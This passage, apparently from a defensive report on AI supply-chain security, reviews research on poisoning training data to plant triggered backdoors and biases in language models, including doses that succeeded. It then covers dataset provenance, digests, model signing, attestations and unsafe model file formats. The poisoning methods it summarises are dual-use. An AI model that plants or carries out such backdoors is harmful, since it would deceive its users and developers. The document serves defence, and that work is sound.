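Those 2,500 documents contained roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. That much poison reliably made base models produce nonsense, but made a finished agent issue the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Issuing the command was more complicated than producing nonsense and had to survive post-training, and either factor could explain the difference.

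### A brand preference that mostly fades

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many web comments reach the training data (see the previous section), also trained models on such poison to make them favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. They used three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned it on clean chat and safety examples. To measure the preference, the researchers checked which of two sentences, identical except for the swapped company names, the model gave the higher probability.

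Before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's company in 52.5% of comparisons when clean and 71.5% at a poison rate of 0.1%. Fine-tuning reduced this shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model started with a similar shift, 18.6 points, but it fell only to 7.4. About 40% of the effect therefore survived in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in each of the two largest. Poison without any conversational labels, which would be harder to filter out, lost all its effect in the largest model after fine-tuning.

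Because the training sets grew with the models, these runs also help show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters more. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At a tenth of that rate, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The number of poisoned tokens predicts these two results much better than the rate does. Other results match less closely. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model's preference by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model's by 11.2.

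### Why the studies disagree about scale

Larger models were more vulnerable after post-training in experiments by Hu and colleagues, but lost more of the poison's effect in experiments by Graf and colleagues. A developer planning a model far larger than any of these can't tell from the results which trend will continue.

The most plausible explanation is that clean fine-tuning has many chances to change a general preference, which can affect the model's answers to all sorts of ordinary questions, but doesn't directly correct a backdoor's response, because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association through later training. Souly and colleagues cite a supporting finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training more often in larger models.

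The difference in measurement explains less. Hu and colleagues' success rates are higher because they count 32 tries, but their single-try rates also rise steeply with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, which can detect a slight leaning that would rarely change what a model writes. Their results after fine-tuning are also noisy for the largest models, with a shift of 0.9 points at 709 million parameters and 2.6 at 1.3 billion.

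The effect of model size is hard to separate from that of the amount of data. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Part of the apparent effect of size could come from this ratio, which Graf and colleagues held constant. The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap, since Graf and colleagues' largest model is smaller than Hu and colleagues' middle one.

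Planting both behaviours in the same set of models would settle much of this. Until someone does, defenders should not count on scale to remove a triggered backdoor. There is more reason to hope that post-training will wear down a general bias, but the evidence covers only one kind of preference in fairly small models.

### Why one example can be enough for a simple model

The fitted line with a flag in the first section showed how a single point can determine a model's response to a feature that honest data never uses. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general version in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker needs to know the type of model, the training method and its settings, the number of examples, and limits on the size of the inputs and outputs, but doesn't need to see any of the training examples.

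The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs. If the inputs have thousands of features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to every honest example, so honest data has little influence on how the model responds along it. The attacker adds one example that lies at distance r in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues proved that this plants a backdoor, with high probability, if

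r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of training examples and R is the greatest length an honest example can have. The overlap τ is the largest cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and any honest example, and C sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large model weights. The product nτR is the worst case, in which every honest example counteracts the poisoned one as much as possible.

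Suppose that n is 1,000, R and C are both 1, and τ is 0.1. Then r must be just over 100, so the poisoned example is about 100 times as long as the longest honest one. With 10,000 examples and the same overlap, it would have to be about 1,000 times as long. The attacker still needs only one example, but it must be longer as the dataset grows, and a simple check on input size would find it. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside, but they report that on real datasets the attack worked at far smaller lengths than the formula requires.

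If honest data has no component along the chosen direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In this case, the poisoned classifier gives the same answers on honest inputs as a clean one, so no accuracy test on honest data could tell them apart.

The proof extends to a basic kind of neural network if its layers are wide enough and training doesn't move its weights too far from their random starting values. It doesn't extend to language models, because their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary and can't be stretched at will. Still, a trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles an unused direction, which may explain why adding clean text did so little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

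### How general damage grows with the poison rate

Untargeted poisoning needs a separate estimate, because it has to compete with honest data on ordinary inputs. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model gets at ordinary text as the poison rate ε rises. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, at higher rates than researchers use for backdoors, and compared each with a clean model with the same design and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly C × ε^a. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

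This is surprising because a simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with one parameter θ, and suppose that the loss (the error that training minimises) is θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poison. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²,

which is smallest at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by ε, and the loss on clean data has risen from 0 to ε². The rise is so small because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a slight shift away from that point costs almost nothing. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of ten reduces the damage by a factor of a hundred. Halder and colleagues proved that the same thing generally happens with any number of parameters, as long as the loss is smooth, training reaches the lowest point, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from there.

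Real training violates these conditions. It stops before reaching the lowest point, and the loss of a large model is almost flat in many directions. Models learn slowly along those directions, and a little poison can eventually push them a long way. In the theory of Halder and colleagues, longer training therefore does two things: it reduces the error that remains on clean data, at a speed described by a number β, and it increases the influence of the poison, at a speed described by γ. Where the two effects balance, the exponent is

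a = 2β / (β + γ).

If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3, and a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage about 22-fold instead of a hundredfold. The theory also allows for a mismatch between the training data and the evaluation text, which adds damage proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues argue that this mismatch dominates in their smaller models.

The exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one setting of a simplified model that the researchers solved exactly, the exponent was 1 when data was plentiful and 0.5 when it was scarce. When data is scarce, a poisoned example often affects a feature with few honest examples to outweigh it. At an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold.

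Applying this theory to language models requires an assumption about how many nearly flat directions there are. Halder and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on one model of about 168 million parameters, so their formula can't yet predict the exponent for a new model. But it does give a reason to distrust the common shortcut of extrapolating from a high poisoning rate to a low one. Suppose a team poisons a test model at a rate of 1% and perplexity rises by 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, perplexity would rise by 0.01% under the square law, but by 0.1% with an exponent of 1. A team that needs to know the damage at low rates should measure it at those rates. Perplexity on clean data doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, whatever the exponent.

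### Choosing a dose for the threat model

A cautious assumption is that a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining, or a few dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning, are enough to plant a backdoor. For general damage, the poisoned share of the training data is a better measure than the count. The table lists the evidence for these assumptions and the main gaps in applying it to a frontier model, which may have many times more parameters and training data than any model in the table.

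| Behaviour | Stage poisoned | Dose and result | Largest model tested | Unknown at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents worked; 100 failed | 13 billion parameters | Whether 250 is still enough with trillions of tokens, and whether the backdoor survives full post-training |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Fine-tuning | About 30 examples for 80% success, by a fitted formula | 8 billion (GPT-3.5-turbo, of undisclosed size, needed more) | Whether the backdoor survives later stages of post-training |
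| Attacker's command after an ordinary string | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens: 92.7% over 32 tries, after post-training | 4 billion | Success at realistic doses, and whether it keeps rising with size |
| Attacker's command after a rare string | Pretraining | 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents: 1.4% over 32 tries, in one run | 4 billion | Whether repeated runs would confirm the figure |
| Preference for a brand, no trigger | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens: 19.0 points before fine-tuning, 2.6 after | 1.3 billion | Whether the effect keeps fading, and whether other beliefs last longer |
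| Misaligned or biased preferences | Preference data | Attacks succeeded, but without a comparable measure of dose | No comparable series of sizes | How many poisoned pairs would be enough |
| Worse text in general | Pretraining | Damage grows as a power of the poison rate | 1.29 billion | The exponent at low rates and after long training |

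## Recording where a dataset came from

If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, nobody is likely to find them by reading through billions. A provenance record sets out where a dataset came from, who handled it and what they did to it. It won't reveal the poisoned documents, because even a complete and accurate record can describe a poisoned source, but it narrows down who could have added them and, once someone finds them, shows which models were trained on them.

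### What to write down

The imaginary company from the threat model trains on web pages. The table shows a record for one of its datasets, a crawl of help forums with duplicates removed.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 40,000 addresses on 212 websites | Who could have written the text |
| Time of collection | 3 March 2026, 09:10 to 17:45 UTC | Whether the crawl came before or after a site was hacked or sold |
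| Collector | The crawler's account and the engineer who ran it | Who could have changed pages before anyone computed a digest |
| Licence | Each site's terms, with a saved copy | Whether the company may keep and share the data |
| Digests | SHA-256 of every page, and of the manifest that lists them | Whether anything has changed since |
| Parent datasets | Digest of the raw crawl | Which earlier data to search |
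| Transformation | Duplicate removal, with code version and settings; 38,100 pages in, 29,400 out | Whether someone else gets the same result |
| Approval | A second engineer, 5 March | Who checked the step, and when |

The parent's digest and the code version are most useful together. Anyone who has the raw crawl, the same code and the same settings can repeat the step and compare the new output's digest with the recorded one. If an insider had slipped 250 extra documents into the original output, the two digests would differ. This works only if the step is repeatable, so code that samples at random must record its random seed. A step in which a language model rewrites pages may produce different text each time, so the team has to keep the output itself, and the record shows only who ran the step and with which model.

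The person who approves a step should not be the one who ran it, and neither should be able to change the record afterwards. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only log. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and a lasting change to an item, such as cropping a picture, gets a new entry. The agencies acknowledge that keeping every entry conflicts with the need to delete old material. One way around this is to delete the content but keep its digest with a note of the deletion.

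*Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on an attack that quietly lowers the accuracy of image classifiers, recommends keeping a canonical copy of the data and checking training files against its SHA-256 or SHA-512 digests. It warns against MD5, an older hash function that is still common. A malicious supplier could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 digest, submit the harmless one for inspection and swap in the poisoned one later.

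### Files, shards, documents or sources

A team can keep one record for each source, each downloaded file, each shard (one of the large files that make up a training set) or each document. Computing the digests takes roughly the same effort in every case, because the computer has to read all the data once. The options differ in how much storage the records need and how much work follows a mismatch.

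The Olmo 3 pipeline had 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so storing one per document would take about 310 gigabytes. Grouping the documents into shards of 100,000 would give 97,000 shards, whose digests would fit into 3.1 megabytes. But if a shard's digest doesn't match, the team knows only that something among its 100,000 documents has changed, and must either discard the whole shard or find a good copy to compare it with. One digest for a whole source would take even less space but locate a change even less precisely.

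Fuller records take more space than digests. If every document carried its own 500 bytes on source, time and licence, the total would grow by almost 5 terabytes, most of it repetition. Storing these details once per source and giving each document a four-byte reference number makes more sense, and the numbers add only 39 gigabytes. The team can compute each shard's digest from the list of its documents' digests. Routine checks need only the shards, and when one fails, the list shows which documents to look at.

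Data that keeps growing is naturally recorded file by file. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a common format for describing datasets, gives the example of share prices that arrive in one file per year. Files for past years get a digest. The current year's file gets none until it stops changing, because every update would otherwise set off a false alarm. Until then, nobody can use the record to tell an update from tampering, so a team that trains on such a file should save its own copy and compute a digest of that copy.

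### When the digests no longer match

Suppose a team obtains a list of one million image addresses with SHA-256 digests and downloads the images a year later. The Conceptual Captions figures from Carlini and colleagues give an idea of what to expect: after five years, 88% of the images were still online, but only a third of the original set still matched. If both losses happened at a steady yearly rate, the shares after one year would be

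0.88^(1/5) ≈ 0.975 and (1/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.80.

The team would therefore receive about 975,000 images, of which roughly 803,000 would match and 172,000 would not.

Most of the 172,000 are probably harmless. When a website shrinks a photograph from 1,200 pixels across to 800, its software recalculates every pixel, and almost all of the file's bytes change. Saving the photograph again with slightly different compression has a similar effect. The team could compute digests from the decoded pixels, so that changes to a file's date or title wouldn't affect them, but resizing still would.

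Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M image files, so Carlini and colleagues compared two later downloads with numerical summaries that an image model had computed from the originals. By a strict threshold, 175 million of the 408 million images had changed after five months and 183 million after nine. Since the number barely rose between the two downloads, some of the difference may come from how the summaries were computed. A digest of each original file would have shown which files had changed.

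The team now has three choices. It could accept the changed images, but then the digests would protect nothing. About 1.5% of the images in COYO-700M were on expired domains. If the same share of this list were, anyone who bought those domains could replace 15,000 images. In the LAION-400M experiment described earlier, 1,000 images were enough for an attack on a dataset 400 times larger.

It could look for archived copies. This is the best option where it works, because a copy that matches the digest is the original file, even if it comes from an untrustworthy mirror. However, searching takes time, and any archive has gaps.

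The team could instead drop the images, as NSA and its partners recommend. That would remove nearly 18% of what the team downloaded. The loss would also be uneven, since a site that re-encodes its pictures tends to re-encode all of them. If most of the photographs of some rare bird came from one such site, the model might have very few pictures of that bird to train on.

A sensible policy is to look for missing images in the archives first and drop any that can't be found there, except those the model really needs. For each exception, someone should check that the domain has not changed hands and that the image matches its caption, then record it as a new item with a new digest, date and approver. A carefully poisoned image could still pass these checks, but the record would keep the exceptions separate, so the team could later remove them and retrain.

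This works only if the digests cover the images themselves. One version of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, included hashes of only each address and caption, which would still match if someone replaced the image. Its makers have since published digests of the image contents for the dataset's main parts. A fresh web crawl has no earlier version to compare with. For this case, NSA and its partners suggest trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites, which makes an attack harder but also discards anything rare.

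### Formats for dataset records

A spreadsheet can hold all the fields in the first table, but other people's software won't read it reliably. Several organisations have published standard formats. Croissant comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, began as formats for software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and now also cover datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has standards for describing data that businesses exchange. C2PA content credentials are signed metadata attached to a single picture, video or recording.

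| Format | What it can express | Who uses it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | Files, digests, the fields inside each file, licence, creator, lineage and conditions of use | Dataset repositories and tools that load data for training | Nothing essential, but digests and lineage are optional |
| SPDX dataset profile | How people collected and prepared the data, its size, known biases and sensitivity, and links to software and models | Teams that check software licences and components | The layout of individual records; much of the history is free text |
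| CycloneDX | Datasets as parts of a system, with digests, licences, owners and custodians | Security teams that track vulnerable software | A detailed, repeatable account of filtering and labelling |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Issuer, origin, dates, method of generation, legal rights and intended use | Companies that buy or share data | Step-by-step processing and proof that files are unchanged |
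| C2PA content credentials | The signed origin and editing history of one media file | Camera makers, photo editors and image generators | The dataset as a whole, and the many web images without credentials |

Croissant is the most natural starting point for a training pipeline. *Croissant*, the paper that introduced it, reported that repositories together holding hundreds of thousands of datasets supported it. Sites that run CKAN, a program for publishing open data, can add it with a plugin. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can describe a dataset's history in a form that software can follow. But a valid Croissant description needs only basic facts such as a name, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a list of files. MLCommons strongly recommends SHA-256 digests for datasets with version numbers but doesn't require them.

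Even a digest in the right field may be useless. The first example in the Croissant specification has two values labelled as SHA-256, but both are 32 characters long, the length of an MD5 digest, instead of 64. The mistake is harmless in an example but easy to make, and downloading the file and checking its digest would catch it in a real record.

Content credentials could help with the resized photographs in the previous example. If the website's software supports them, it can record the resizing as a signed edit, which lets the downloader distinguish a resized photograph from a replaced one. Many websites strip the metadata instead. According to a description of the technology quoted by NSA and its partners, the metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true".

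These formats define fields, but a team still has to decide which ones to fill. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, including ten for each dataset: name, description, content, identifier, digest, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance includes where the data came from, how it was collected, processed and labelled and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. Dependencies cover the software that processed the data and any dataset from which it largely derives.

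This is most of what a defender needs, but the group asks for a version, a timestamp and the name of the hash function only for models, not for datasets. A dataset's digest is hard to check without knowing which hash function produced it. The group also doesn't ask who approved each step. It warns that a bill of materials does little unless a team connects it to tools that act on it, such as vulnerability scanners.

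### What audits have found

Existing records are often incomplete or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit of 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts traced each dataset's source and licence, partly by hand. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%.

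The audit covered legal risk, not tampering. But a licence is one of the easier facts to check, because the original creator usually states it somewhere. If people who copy and repackage datasets lose even the licence, they are unlikely to have kept collection times or filter versions. The audited datasets are also used at a stage of training where a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to poison a model, and a collection that combines many datasets of uncertain origin gives an attacker many places to put them.

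A team that downloads such a collection should therefore try to verify the publisher's record. It can usually confirm the parent datasets by comparing samples with the originals. If it cannot establish who collected part of the data or when, recording "unknown" is more useful than guessing, because it marks the data to examine first if the model starts producing bad outputs.

### Official guidance

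The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners is the most detailed official advice on protecting training data. They wrote it mainly for US government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten general practices begin with using reliable sources and tracking provenance. Next come digests, to protect data in storage and transit, and digital signatures on every revision. The others are ordinary data security measures, including access controls, encryption and secure deletion.

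The agencies' more specific advice covers data from outside sources. People who publish lists of web data should attach a digest to every item, download the items again periodically, and remove or review any that have changed. Users should sign a dataset when they take it in and check the data store's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole store. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This certification offers limited assurance because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign it.

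The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year suggest that this does little against a backdoor, although it may still reduce general damage.

The closest thing to a successor is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published in March 2026. It is the New Zealand edition of joint guidance from eight countries, and it covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. According to a list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), NSA was the only US agency to join, and the new material includes advice to quarantine outside data. The guidance advises teams to hold this data on isolated systems and scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before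 moving it elsewhere. It also tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems.

The guidance has weaker evidence of real attacks. It states that joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and links to the May 2025 document. That document describes poisoning as something malicious actors do, but doesn't identify any incidents.

In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* updated the requirements for software in general. These requirements also apply to AI systems, because the G7 list only adds to the ordinary record of a system's software.

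### Disclosure laws

None of this guidance is binding, but two sets of laws require developers to publish information about their training data. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained on. Providers of models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers list the main datasets and, for scraped text and images, the domains that contributed most.

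California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Institute for Law & AI says the law focuses narrowly on the sources and technical characteristics of the data.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is challenging the California law on constitutional grounds. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it because, as Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports, the company had not shown that the law would affect trade secrets. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

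According to the same newsletter, the California law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. That also makes the law less useful against poisoning. If someone finds poison in a public dataset, a customer might learn from a summary that a model's developer used that dataset, and perhaps which months the developer collected it in. To find out whether the poisoned items were in the developer's copy, the customer would need the digests, which neither law requires anyone to publish.

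## Signing and recording models and other components

The imaginary company in the threat model builds on a language model that somebody else trained. It can keep complete records of its own data, but for the base model it depends on what the publisher discloses and how much of that the company can check.

### Three kinds of signed claim

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced or what properties it has. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides attestations about models into integrity, provenance and property claims.

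An integrity claim is a signed statement that a model file has a particular digest. A buyer can check the digest and the signature, but still has to trust that the model was sound when the signer signed it.

A provenance claim describes how the producer made the model and from what inputs. It lets the buyer apply rules, such as rejecting any model trained on a dataset known to be poisoned. But the buyer usually can't check that the producer used those inputs and no others.

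A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. If the buyer can rerun the benchmark, the claim mainly saves time. If A attests that the model has no backdoor, the buyer has no test that would confirm it and must rely on A's judgement.

CoSAI's reasoning is that a buyer who catches A in a false claim can stop trusting A. This deters lying but not honest mistakes.

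### Signing a model step by step

A language model is usually a folder of files. It holds the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens and, for chat models, a template that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe the procedure:

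1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file. It can split very large files into portions and process them in parallel.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest with a standard layout.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. The publisher puts the signed manifest in a small separate file beside the model. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the method works with any format.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

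If an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the chat template but leaves the weights alone, a signature that covers only the weights remains valid. With OMS, the template's digest no longer matches and step 5 fails. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which studies this type of attack, acknowledges that signing and verifying the whole bundle would prevent its attack. It adds that this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as something to edit. CoSAI also suggests that hubs could reject files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list.

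CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading, which can be slow. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how long it takes to deliver models of up to 140 gigabytes to the servers that run them. Computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while computing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. With the faster method, however, another program on the server could change the files after the check.

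### Signing with a key or an identity

In key-based signing, the publisher uses the same private key for months or years. This is simple, but anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher until users learn to reject it.

Identity-based signing uses no long-lived key. The main system is Sigstore, an open-source project. The signer logs in through an existing account, which may belong to a person or to an automated build job. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and expires after about ten minutes. The signing software signs the model and deletes the key, and a public log records the event. Users can therefore check later that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log also helps a company notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name.

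The user has to specify which account to expect, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature. Someone who takes over the right account can also sign, but normally only while they control it. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw in Sigstore that removed this limit. An attacker with one stolen login token could forge signatures indefinitely, because Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which a single fixed signature is valid for every message. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. Teams that rely on Sigstore should check that they have the update.

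### Which hubs sign, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter, having signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't reveal tampering between training and signing. Kaggle, Google's model hub, has experimented with automatically signing models under the uploader's account, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

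Hugging Face instead lets authors sign each change to a repository with their own key, and marks valid signatures with a "Verified" badge, according to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. In the most recent count, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had to trust the badge because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Both findings are old, and NVIDIA has since bought Hugging Face, as Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. NVIDIA could therefore extend its own practice to the larger hub.

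A publisher's signature protects only users who verify it (step 5), and there seem to be no figures on how often they do. Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual", which suggests that it is uncommon.

### Linking a model to its data and software

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, specifies what the record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the identity of the system that did the work, its instructions and settings, and the digests of everything it used. The record uses the in-toto format, in which each statement identifies one or more files by digest and contains a claim about them.

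For the company's finished model, the record would give the digests of the base model, the web dataset's manifest, the contractor's labelled examples and the training code. A bill of materials in CycloneDX or SPDX format lists the same components in an inventory that other software can search. The digests make these links reliable, since a name like "version 2" can refer to different files at different times. If someone finds poison in the web dataset, the company can search its bills of materials for the manifest's digest. A customer who has fine-tuned the company's model can likewise search for the model's digest.

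An accurate record of a build doesn't guarantee that the build is clean. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the company's own release system produced the first malicious releases, with valid attestations. The attackers used a stolen password-like token to upload a later batch, which had no attestations. This difference helped investigators separate the two batches, but a user who checked the attestations would have accepted the first.

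*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that enforces such claims before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs, and the publisher signs them as in-toto attestations. Release claims cover details such as the file format, embedded code and security scan results, and come as a CycloneDX bill of materials. The gate checks the evidence, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing so someone can supply the evidence or repackage the file.

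This four-page position paper has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delays and false alarms, and they acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could pass. A gate that required signed training claims would quarantine most of what is on public hubs today. A company could start by requiring them only for base models, where one poisoned file affects every product built on it.

Many users also run a file that the original publisher never signed. People who run open models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, with the weights compressed to around four bits each. Compression changes the bytes, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter's signature on a backdoored copy is just as valid.

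### Why training is hard to repeat

The best check on a provenance claim would be to repeat the process it describes and compare digests. Liu and Tsai tested whether this is possible for quantization, a much smaller job than training. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about the software build for an outsider to repeat the quantization from the record alone.

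They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, and succeeded with seven once they worked out what was missing. One missing item was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Another was the list of the parts of the model that the converter had compressed less than the rest. They also tried to recompute a file of statistics that guides the compression, using the same text as the publisher. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were typically only about 0.005%, but they changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the result.

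Training makes this problem worse. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, but subtracting first gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and every update builds on earlier rounding errors. Two untampered runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights and completely different digests. Even if a team forces a fixed order, checking the whole run takes as much computing as the original training and requires similar hardware.

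### Proving what a model was trained on

One proposal is for the publisher to save many checkpoints and commit to the data used between them. A verifier then picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. If the run has N stretches, the attacker has tampered with m of them and the verifier repeats k, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

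1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If the verifier repeats 100 of 1,000 stretches of training, it has a 65% chance of catching an attacker who tampered with ten stretches, but only a 10% chance if the attacker tampered with one. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would easily fit into one stretch, although they scattered theirs through the whole run.

Rounding makes this worse because the verifier has to accept small differences. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this tolerance can hide in quantized models. Random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between computers, and their statistical test did not detect a small edit aimed at particular words. They concluded that verification should rely on exact matches, which are rarely possible in large training runs.

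Trusted hardware lets a buyer check how a model was made without repeating the work. A protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Kliukovkin describes Atlas, a research system that combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole life cycle. The buyer still has to trust the chip's maker and its defences against tampering, and the protection has to extend to every machine in the run. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the buyer check the run mathematically instead of trusting the hardware, and could keep the data secret, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers.

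Each of these methods could detect that a publisher secretly added data to a run, but none can show whether the declared data was clean. If the publisher declares only a digest and keeps the data private, the buyer can't examine the data either.

### Files that run code on loading

Attackers can also use a model file to take over the computer that loads it. They usually do this with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object instead of just its contents. Those instructions can import and call functions. Legitimate model files need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. The function runs while the file is loading, before anyone gives the model an input.

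Pickle files are still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Safetensors, a safer format, stores a list of arrays followed by their numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format cannot express instructions. Loading can still run code if the loader has a bug. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code despite security features meant to prevent it. The study examined tools that rebuild a complete model, including its structure, which is harder than loading weights alone.

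A safe file format does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors copies every parameter, so the street-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues would still misread the same stop signs. Finding such a backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour.

### Malicious models on public hubs

Counts of malicious models vary widely with what the scanner looks for. Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had scanned more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), according to The Next Web (2026).

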